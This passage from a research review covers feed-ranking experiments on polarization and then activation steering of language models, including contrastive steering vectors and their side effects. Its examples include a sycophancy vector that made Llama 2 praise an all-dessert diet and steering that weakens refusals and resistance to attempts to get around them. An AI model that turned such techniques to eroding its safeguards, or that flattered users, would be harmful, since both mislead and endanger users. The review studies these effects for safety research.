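The effect could be due to chance, because the researchers had ten primary outcomes, and with that many, one is fairly likely to pass the 5% test by luck. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they shared one control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five estimates together. Piccardi and colleagues provide better support, since they found an effect of similar size with different people and a different ranking. The two sizes are only roughly comparable, though, because their two degrees refer to warmth toward the other party and the 1.5 degrees to the gap between the parties.

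Feeds could affect attitudes more than this small effect suggests, because participants spent little time on the altered feeds. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of five or six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Their phones still showed the platforms' usual feeds. Moving posts by 15 places is a drastic change to a feed, but less so for someone who looks at it for only three minutes a day.

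The results also fit the null result from Facebook better than the headlines suggest, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Together, the experiments suggest that rankings can shift affective polarization in a chosen direction, but only slightly and without dependably changing related attitudes such as empathy or support for violence.

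### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments so far changed the feeds of people who had already used an algorithmic feed, often for years. If the algorithm has its main effect early on, experiments that change the feed later could understate its influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* with people who had been avoiding the algorithm.

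In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed. The assignment moved half of that group to the algorithmic feed and about half of the other users to the chronological feed.

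Turning on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. An index of all the policy and news questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

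Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index moved 0.02 standard deviations further to the right, a change that was not statistically significant. More than three times as many people took part in this comparison, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither switch affected affective polarization or party allegiance.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. They collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had more conservative posts (17.1% vs. 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% vs. 21.5%), and fewer from news organizations (11.3% vs. 26.7%). People who were new to the algorithm then began to follow more conservative accounts, especially activists. By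 the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their *chronological* feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows these accounts, and so still sees much of what the algorithm introduced.

This could also help explain why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram, since those users had long been following accounts that an algorithm had shown them. This explanation isn't needed for affective polarization, though, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was turned on.

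The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who lost it were a different group. They had chosen the algorithmic feed or left it as the default, and they may react differently to what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers can't exclude differences in personality, such as a desire for control. New follows are also unlikely to account for the whole initial shift. Among participants who shared their account names, switching the algorithm on raised the proportion who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 points, less than the change in views on Zelensky. The algorithm was still choosing posts when the researchers asked for opinions, and those posts could have influenced the answers directly.

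If the explanation is right, reversing a ranking change does not undo all its effects, which limits the operator's control whether those effects are large or small. X can restore an old ranking in a day, but users keep the lists of accounts they built up in the meantime. In the sleep reminder experiment, a temporary boost also had effects that outlasted it.

The shift to the right may have been an unintended side effect of ranking for engagement, although Elon Musk's preferences as owner could also have contributed in 2023. The algorithm favored posts with far more engagement, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

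### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people and left the rest of the platform the same. Stray and colleagues expect a change to everyone's feed to have a larger effect, for two reasons. Less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts, so each person's change would improve what others see. Journalists, politicians and other producers would also have a reason to write more constructively if that was how to reach an audience. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure either effect, because a few thousand people with a browser extension are too few to change what most users see or how politicians write.

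*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) shows how one person's clicks can affect the next person's feed. Each of the 1,534 participants chose one of ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from left to right, and said whether they would like or share it. In one version, everyone saw the same list, and each click moved an article up. In the other, the left, center and right groups each had their own list, and a like or share counted as 100 extra clicks.

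People with stronger views liked and shared more, so they had more influence over the ranking in the second version. The articles they chose rose to the top, where more moderate people on the same side saw and clicked on them. Left- and right-leaning participants chose extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than in the first version. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks rather than opinions, and they changed two features of the ranking at once. But their result supports the general point that users affect one another through a ranking, an effect that an experiment on isolated users would mostly miss.

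The platform-wide effect of a constructive ranking could be several times the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues measured, or it could be close to zero. Producers might learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, for instance by adding a compassionate opening to a hostile post, just as they can chase likes with clickbait. Users might look elsewhere for the posts they miss. On Facebook, users shown fewer like-minded posts engaged more readily with those that remained. A platform could measure the effect by changing the feeds of whole communities at once and comparing those communities with others.

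### Do platforms lack the means or the will?

One version of the incentives argument holds that platforms could make their users less hostile but would lose engagement by doing so. The evidence from Facebook partly supports it. Four of the five rankings reduced desktop time there by 5% to 8%, a loss that would matter to a company that sells advertising, although one of these reductions was significant only at the 10% level. The exception was Diverse Approval, which also had the smallest estimated effect on polarization.

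On X, however, lost engagement is a poor explanation for why the company hasn't adopted a ranking that demotes toxic posts. Such a ranking was among the best at reducing polarization, and it raised time on X by about 16%. When Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts, they found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts on X, though a larger sample might have revealed a small loss. The company may not know about the benefit, or it may have other reasons, such as the worse experiences that some of the rankings caused. X does have a clear commercial reason to prefer its algorithm to a chronological feed, because switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

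The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also gives some idea of what happens when the people designing feeds want to improve them. Its designers had no advertising to sell and had to convince a panel of experts that their ideas might work. They still moved polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations, and most of the other outcomes they hoped to improve did not detectably change. This counts against the idea that platforms are holding back a powerful and well-understood tool.

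A defender of the incentive argument can answer that these researchers had much weaker means than a platform has. They could not change feeds on phones, and their server had half a second to rank each batch of posts. They also had to choose most of their rankings in advance, while a platform could keep adjusting its ranking in response to user surveys. Only a platform could gather much of the missing knowledge, such as how producers would respond or whether the effects would grow over several years. Platforms have little commercial reason to run those experiments, so a lack of will may partly explain why the means are still so poor.

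## Activation steering and the other behaviors it moves

When an operator changes a feed, the side effects depend partly on how people respond, such as by following new accounts or writing different posts. Steering a language model is simpler because there is no audience to react and no retraining. A researcher can add a vector to the model's activations, run the same prompts as before and compare the answers. Behaviors other than the target still change, so at least some side effects must arise inside the model.

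### How to build and apply a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced a widely used version of the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). To make a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they ran Llama 2 twice on each question in a large multiple-choice set, ending the first run with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the second with the letter of the alternative. They recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted the second run's activations from the first's, and averaged the differences over all the questions. Both runs contain the same question, so its topic and wording cancel out.

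Ong and colleagues build their vectors in the same way, from about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior. In pair $k$, the prompt $x_k^+$ shows the behavior and $x_k^-$ suppresses it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt, the steering vector $v$ for $N$ pairs is

$$v=\frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert},\qquad \bar\delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_k^+)-h_\ell(x_k^-)\right]$$

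Dividing by the length of $\bar\delta$ gives $v$ a length of 1, so it carries only a direction. To steer, the software replaces each token's activations at that layer with

$$h_\ell'=h_\ell+\alpha\,\bar n_\ell\,v$$

Here $\bar n_\ell$ is the typical length of the activations at layer $\ell$, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. With an $\alpha$ of 0.02, the added vector is 2% as long as typical activations. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behavior. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector is added at layer 16 of 34, to every token of the prompt and the answer, and later layers run as usual. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector only to tokens after the user's prompt.

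Activation steering can reverse a model's advice. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 praised the idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

The subtraction in the first equation may cause some side effects, because it cancels only what the two prompts in a pair have in common. If the prompts that show a behavior also tend to call for longer or friendlier answers, that difference stays in the vector.

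### Early evidence of side effects

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering damaged the model's general knowledge, using ten exam questions from each of 57 subjects, and found little effect. Later work suggests that such a test can miss most of what changes. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three small open models and measured the results in nine areas related to safety. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whichever area the researchers steered. Social behaviors, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, were among the most affected, worsening by as much as 76%.

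The side effects also differed between models. Steering against hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, so an operator can't assume that a side effect will go in the same direction on another model. Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt resembles the ones it is meant for. This usually reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

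Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported similar surprises in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic got its vectors from dictionary learning rather than from pairs of prompts. This technique finds millions of directions in a model's activations, called *features*, many of which are active on a recognizable kind of text. Turning up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge had made the model talk about the bridge. The researchers then measured how turning each of 29 features related to social bias and politics up or down changed the model's answers on multiple-choice tests, at strengths that left its general abilities mostly intact.

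Many features affected their own subject as expected. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views, for example, raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives had welcome side effects, reducing bias in all nine categories of the test.

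Anthropic attributed some of these surprises to the labels. An automated procedure had labeled each feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that activates on discussions of gender bias need not make the model less biased when an operator steers with it. The evidence is limited, because the researchers tested only 29 of millions of features and drew only ten answers per question, which made the results noisy. Still, the distinction between recognizing a behavior and producing it proved useful for forecasting.

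### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

Each of these studies measured a modest number of outcomes chosen for a particular concern. Ong and colleagues scored a wider range of 67 behaviors, covering safety and common chatbot uses such as coding, tutoring, customer support and creative writing. Their three open-weight models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

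A behavior can change only in situations where it could appear. A request to fix a bug, for instance, gives a model little reason to show empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: vague requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline harmful requests.

For each vector, they first found the range of strengths, positive and negative, over which the model's text stayed coherent. They then ran every prompt at five strengths across that range, four times each, and the scoring model rated all 20 answers. For one prompt and one scored behavior, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The *cross-effect* of steering behavior $i$ on behavior $j$ is the average slope over the 96 prompts, multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range:

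$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\cdot\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\beta_{ijp}$$

where $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope for prompt $p$. If the line for initiative rises from 2.0 at one end of the range to 2.4 at the other, that prompt contributes 0.4 points. The full table of cross-effects took about 128,000 answers per model.

Cross-effects were significant in a third of the pairs on Gemma-3-4B, compared with about half on the other two models. The median effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points is the change from the strongest push against a behavior to the strongest push toward it, so pushing the unsteered model in one direction would produce roughly half of that. The largest effects are far bigger than the median. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

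Vectors in random directions barely moved the scores, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control covered few cases, but it suggests that side effects depend on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model. The table was also fairly reproducible. Versions built from two separate halves of the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order.

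### One pattern behind much of the change

The side effects follow a common pattern. Each steered behavior can be given a number $a_i$ for how far its vector pushes the model toward elaborate answers, and each scored behavior a number $b_j$ for how much it responds to that push. Their product predicts each cell of the table, $\Delta_{ij}\approx a_i b_j$. With the best-fitting numbers, these predictions account for about 64% of the variance in each of the three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end of the scale, and punchy writing and minimal answers are at the other.

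Response length explains at most 19% of the cross-effects, and the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for it, so the vectors do more than make answers longer or shorter. They also checked whether the scoring model tended to give related behaviors similar scores. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest common pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance, so most of the structure comes from steering.

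By one measure, the whole table contains the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when its values are shuffled. This makes the side effects easier to describe but also suggests that an operator who combined several vectors would struggle to set many behaviors separately.

Other factors explain about half of the individual side effects better than the main pattern does, so an operator who knew only that pattern would miss a lot. Safety is especially difficult because the pattern accounts for most of the side effects on core safety behaviors in Qwen2.5-7B but less than half in the two Gemma models. A developer who found in Qwen that more elaborate answers came with a certain change in refusals could not rely on the same relationship in Gemma.

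### Why the effects need not be mutual

The side effects of steering can be asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosure made the answers less thorough. One possible reason is that an exhaustive answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of the subject.

Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B). These opposite signs are unlikely to be due to chance. When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half and measured each half separately, both signs were the same in the two halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

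A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers. Each behavior has a steering vector, which pushes the activations, and a set of readout weights, which determine how strongly the behavior appears for given activations. The values are invented:

| Behavior | Steering vector | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

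A vector's effect on a behavior is the sum of each number in the vector multiplied by the behavior's matching weight. The thoroughness vector changes disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, and the disclosure vector changes thoroughness by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. These two effects differ because the calculations use different vectors and different weights. Each vector also strengthens its own behavior, thoroughness by 1 and disclosure by 1.1.

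This is a problem for the usual way of guessing at side effects, which is to compare steering vectors by their *cosine similarity*. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the example it is 0.6, whichever vector comes first. Every similarity measure is symmetric by definition, so any forecast based on similarity alone must be the same in both directions, and it will get at least one sign wrong whenever the two effects have opposite signs.

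In practice, similarity does much worse than this argument requires. A measure that erred only once in each opposite pair would still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the effects in mutual pairs. But cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects for behaviors left out of the fitting, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. A vector's direction is evidently a poor predictor of what the later layers will do with it. The best version of the measure also differed between models, so an operator would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

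Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found one-sided effects in six other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They studied only refusal and sycophancy, and removed a behavior's directions from the activations instead of adding a vector. Removing the directions for one category of refusal could strongly affect a second category, while removing the second category's directions had little effect on the first. Overlap between two categories helped show which pairs could interact, but some pairs with large overlap hardly affected each other. Strong effects tended to come from categories whose directions lay close to those that separate refusing from complying in general.

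Similarity can work well for predicting a narrower effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how similar vectors were to a model's "refusal direction". In five of six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in how much steering weakened or strengthened resistance to attempts to get around refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this kind of similarity and the effect on refusal, but they used ordinary and borderline requests that didn't try to get around refusals. A developer might reasonably treat an unfavorable similarity as a warning, though a reassuring one is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

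### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecasting method that treats the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently, as the small example does. Its only inputs are 1,288 to 2,039 answers from the unsteered model, the activations recorded while the model wrote them, and the scores for all 67 behaviors.

The first step is to train a *probe* for each behavior. A probe is a set of weights $r_j$ that estimates the score for behavior $j$ from the activations at a layer four or five layers above the one where steering takes place. It only has to recognize the behavior in ordinary text, so it also works for behaviors that no vector can reliably steer. The second step is to fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at the higher layer from those at the lower one. The forecast then follows the vector $v_i$ through the intervening layers and reads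 off the result:

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle W v_i,\ r_j\rangle$$

The brackets stand for the same multiplying and adding as in the example. If the result is positive, steering toward $i$ should strengthen $j$, and if it is negative, steering toward $i$ should weaken $j$.

The researchers tested the method by hiding the measured side effects of steering one behavior at a time and forecasting them. They checked whether the forecasts had the right sign in the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects. For each new vector, they also ranked the other behaviors from most weakened to most strengthened and computed the correlation between the forecast and measured rankings.

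| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct sign, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The forecast is clearly better than always guessing the more common sign, which would have been right in 50% to 58% of cases. Its advantage over cosine similarity in predicting the sign is small and could be due to chance in each model. Its advantage is clearer in ranking a vector's side effects, and it also covers behaviors that have no steering vector. Its ranking still falls well short of the 0.83 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes, since using the real change in activations instead of the predicted one improved the results only modestly.

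The method is weaker at predicting how much a behavior will change. That depends mainly on the behavior itself, because some behaviors shift easily under almost any vector. Ranking behaviors by how much other vectors had moved them identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but this requires first measuring many of those effects.

These results suggest that side effects are at least partly predictable. An operator with a couple of thousand ordinary answers can guess better than chance which behaviors will rise and which will fall. But checking only the tenth of cases that the forecast flags would catch about a fifth of the largest side effects, and catching around two-thirds would require checking half of all cases. The forecast is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for deciding what to skip.

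### Where the links come from and whether they can be removed

A forecast doesn't explain why two behaviors are linked. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store more concepts than they have separate directions for, so a push along one direction also affects other concepts. Training data can also create links. Hahm and colleagues trained models on documents about fictitious characters such as Quanquer. In these models, activation steering toward one of a character's two traits could bring out the other, as a standing instruction did.

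If some links are accidents of training, it may be possible to remove them from a vector without losing its intended effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, largely managed this for safety in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the part of a vector that weakened safety contributed little to its intended effect, and removing that part restored safety to near or above its original level. *STR* (2026) instead trains a replacement for part of the model to protect other behaviors during steering. Both methods support the view that the tools are still immature. But researchers have to specify what to protect, so neither method offers much defense against side effects nobody has anticipated.

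An operator could also prompt the model for the behavior instead of steering it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that no form of activation steering produced more of the target behavior than a good prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Prompts had side effects too, making answers slightly less relevant to the user's request in one test. Anthropic had also found, in preliminary experiments, that prompting and feature steering spilled over into other political topics to a similar extent. Some of the coupling between behaviors therefore seems to come from the model rather than the operator's choice of tool.

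Side effects can also be beneficial. In several cases, weak steering improved scores that Yang and colleagues had not targeted, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the behaviors are linked, since a small random disturbance would not be expected to help in only one direction.

### How far the measurements reach

The largest model that Ong and colleagues tested has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The findings from Claude 3 Sonnet and from models with 70 billion parameters make it unlikely that side effects occur only in small models, but they don't show that the 64% pattern or the accuracy of the forecasts would hold in larger ones.

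Side effects also depend on the choice of prompts. When Yang and colleagues tested steering in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target behavior usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but the side effects tended to be worse. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of the answers more in these languages than in English. A table of side effects from 96 prompts could fail to show this kind of difference.

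All the scores also come from language models. A second model from another family largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored, but two models can make the same mistake. In a human check, one of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviors without seeing the model's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The researcher's ratings and the model's scores met the agreed standard for only four behaviors, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. For the other 11, the table may still show that the answers changed, but it is less certain that a person would describe the change the same way.

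## How the cost of activation steering grows with its strength

Steering a language model more strongly, with a longer vector, produces more of the target behavior, but past some point the model starts to get ordinary questions wrong. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved two theorems about this trade-off in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. Under their assumptions, the target behavior at first grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated questions grows with the square of the strength.

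### A floor under the target behavior and a ceiling on accuracy

Both theorems concern the last step in producing a token, where the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's score makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Steering at earlier layers changes the final layer's activations, which changes these scores.

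The behavior theorem divides answers into good and bad ones, such as refusing a harmful request and fulfilling it. The behavior score $B$ is the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The theorem assumes that steering raises the score of every good answer by more than that of any bad answer, with a margin that grows in proportion to the strength $r$. Then

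$$B(r)\ \ge\ \tanh\left(kr+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\right)$$

where $B_0$ is the behavior score without steering and $k$ is the slope, which depends on the margin and on how far steering moves the final activations. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The slope in the published theorem is twice the one its proof arrives at, so an operator may need twice the strength that the theorem implies.

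The accuracy theorem covers questions that have nothing to do with the target behavior. It assumes that steering shifts the scores of the likeliest answers by random amounts, regardless of which answer is correct. Suppose that two wrong answers are equally likely, and that steering adds 1 to one score, subtracts 1 from the other and leaves the correct answer's score alone. Relative to the correct answer, one wrong answer becomes 2.72 times as likely and the other 0.37 times, so together they gain 54%. At half the strength the factors are 1.65 and 0.61, and the gain is only 13%. Half the strength does about a quarter of the damage. The general result is

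$$P(r)\ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,c\,(1+q\,r^2)}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, $q$ is larger when the noise is larger, and $c$ allows for less evenly balanced cases. In the balanced example, $c$ is 1.

### Why a little steering can be a good bargain

Take a model that gives a good response a quarter of the time, so that $B_0$ is −0.5, and answers 90% of unrelated questions correctly. With $k=1$, $q=0.5$ and $c=1$, the two bounds are:

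| Strength | Behavior score, at least | Good responses, at least | Accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 48% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 71% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 50% |

Increasing the steering strength from 0 to 0.5 raises the share of good responses by about 23 percentage points and lowers the ceiling on accuracy by about one point. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the share of good responses by only five points and lowers the ceiling by 25.

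An operator who wants a guarantee of good behavior loses more accuracy when answers are longer. If a 100-token answer counts as good only when every token is good, and each token starts from the same odds, then making 95% of answers good requires a strength of about 4.35 instead of 2. At that strength, accuracy can be at most 46%. Steering strongly enough to guarantee good behavior therefore reduces accuracy much more than steering just enough to shift an average.

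The accuracy theorem is weaker than the table suggests. It gives only a ceiling on accuracy, so it can show that strong steering lowers accuracy but not that weak steering preserves it. Outside the ideal case, $c$ is at most 0.5. The ceiling for this model then starts at 95%, above its actual accuracy, and shows no loss until the strength reaches 1.4. The theorem also holds only with probability $1-2/T$, where $T$ is the number of likely answers, which is 80% for ten answers and 50% for four. In the remaining cases, steering happens to favor the correct answer most or least among the likely answers.

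Measurements roughly fit the shape of both curves. Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B toward refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. The behavior score followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to move it from negative to positive for every behavior. Accuracy on exam questions in law, genetics and computer science was highest near zero strength and fell on either side roughly like a parabola. The fitted slopes $k$ ranged from 0.5 to 3. The fitted values of $q$ were about 0.05 to 0.22, so the measured loss in performance grew more gently than in the table.

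A separate theory gives a better reason to expect weak steering to add little error. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Because training has brought the model's prediction error to a minimum, a small push in any direction barely changes it. At strengths near zero, the error therefore grows with the square of the strength. The researchers found this pattern in eleven real models, using a million tokens of web text. At very high strengths the error levels off, because the steering vector dominates and the model makes the same predictions whatever the prompt.

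### Do good and bad answers separate cleanly?

The behavior theorem assumes that every good answer gains more from steering than any bad one. Wolf and colleagues checked a weaker condition. For three harmful instructions per model, they measured the distance between the average good answer and the average bad answer, and found that it grew with the steering strength. But the averages can move apart even if a few bad answers gain more from steering than some good ones.

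The slopes they estimated this way were also lower, between 0.1 and 0.4. With a slope of 0.1, the guaranteed behavior score in the example would not rise to zero until the strength reached 5.5. The models behaved much better than this, so the theorem does not guarantee most of the improvement the researchers observed.

They also proved a version that allows some bad answers on the wrong side, if these are improbable before steering. The floor on the behavior score then drops by an amount that grows exponentially with the strength. Suppose these bad answers start out a thousandth as likely as the good ones, and steering favors them at a rate of 1 per unit of strength. The drop is only 0.015 at a strength of 2 but 0.30 at a strength of 5, so more steering would eventually weaken the guarantee.

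Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength usually made the target concept more frequent along an S-shaped curve, as their theory predicts. But for some concepts and layers, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

### Is the damage random?

To test the noise assumption, Wolf and colleagues took the ten most likely tokens for each exam question and measured how steering shifted their scores relative to the correct answer's score. The shifts roughly followed a bell curve, and their spread grew in proportion to the steering strength. This is plausible for exam questions because a vector built from racist statements contains little information about which medical genetics answer is right.

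The assumption fits the behaviors that Ong and colleagues measured much less well, because most of the variation in the side effects followed a single pattern. The side effects also grew almost linearly with steering strength. Weaker steering therefore doesn't reduce the side effects relative to the target behavior, because halving the strength roughly halves both.

Both findings can be true. A trained model is already close to its best at predicting text, so a small push hardly changes how well it predicts. But there is no reason for its initiative or thoroughness to be at a maximum or minimum, so a small push can raise or lower them in proportion to its strength. This is a problem for an operator who turns the strength down until exam scores recover, because the scores recover faster than the other side effects shrink. They can look almost normal while the model's manner is still noticeably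 different.

The noise assumption can fail even for exam scores. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors produced one-sided gains on a test of general knowledge.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers another explanation, that strong steering does damage by pushing activations out of the region the model normally uses, so later layers process them badly. The paper models the damage as depending mainly on how far the activations have moved. If this explanation is right, methods that keep activations closer to that region should do less damage for the same steering effect.

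### How much strength an operator can use

An operator can set a limit on the damage and look for the strongest steering that stays within it. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, each steered in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while lowering scores on three standard ability tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then repeated the measurements on new questions at the same strength.

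With a limit of 1 point on the loss, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength. On the new questions, 23 of the other 24 still showed the intended effect, but only nine of them also stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 combinations met both conditions, and with 5 points, 43 did. Some of the failures under the 1-point limit probably reflect the size of the tests, because about 1,500 questions are too few to confirm reliably that a loss is smaller than one point.

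The limit protected only the abilities that Raj included in it. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by about ten points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. In free-form answers, hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether the model was steered toward it or away from it, which is what general damage to the model would produce.

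The loss on other tasks also depends on the method. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) chose strengths only for their effect on the target, and ordinary steering then reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance on other tasks by 50% to 75%. The paper's own variant, which restricts the steering direction, kept over 95% of the effect on the target and reduced that performance by less than 10%. Even if the loss always rises with the square of the strength, better methods can make the curve much shallower.

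### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting in a test suite called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods: 19 forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The targets were 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers. Of the 15 metrics, one measures success on the target and 11 measure side effects, such as changes in math ability, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The other three measure how well a method transfers to other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

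The most effective form of steering, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength from token to token. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised the target score by 1.20 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B. The average side effect was a loss of 11% of each metric's range on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model. A-PSR raised the target score more than a tailored prompt did, but with more side effects.

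No form of steering beats a good prompt on both counts, and this finding hardly depends on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the 11 metrics, and the prompt remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them on each model. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, that figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

The vectors came from English examples, so the tests in other languages show what happens on unfamiliar input. Each cell in the table below gives the English figure, then the average for the four other languages. Both measures range from 0 to 2. The tailored prompt is an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept, while the fixed prompt is the same one-line instruction for every concept. DiffMean is a plain difference vector.

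| Model and method | Gain in target | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, tailored prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| 2B, fixed prompt | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| 2B, DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 |
| 9B, tailored prompt | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 |
| 9B, fixed prompt | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 |
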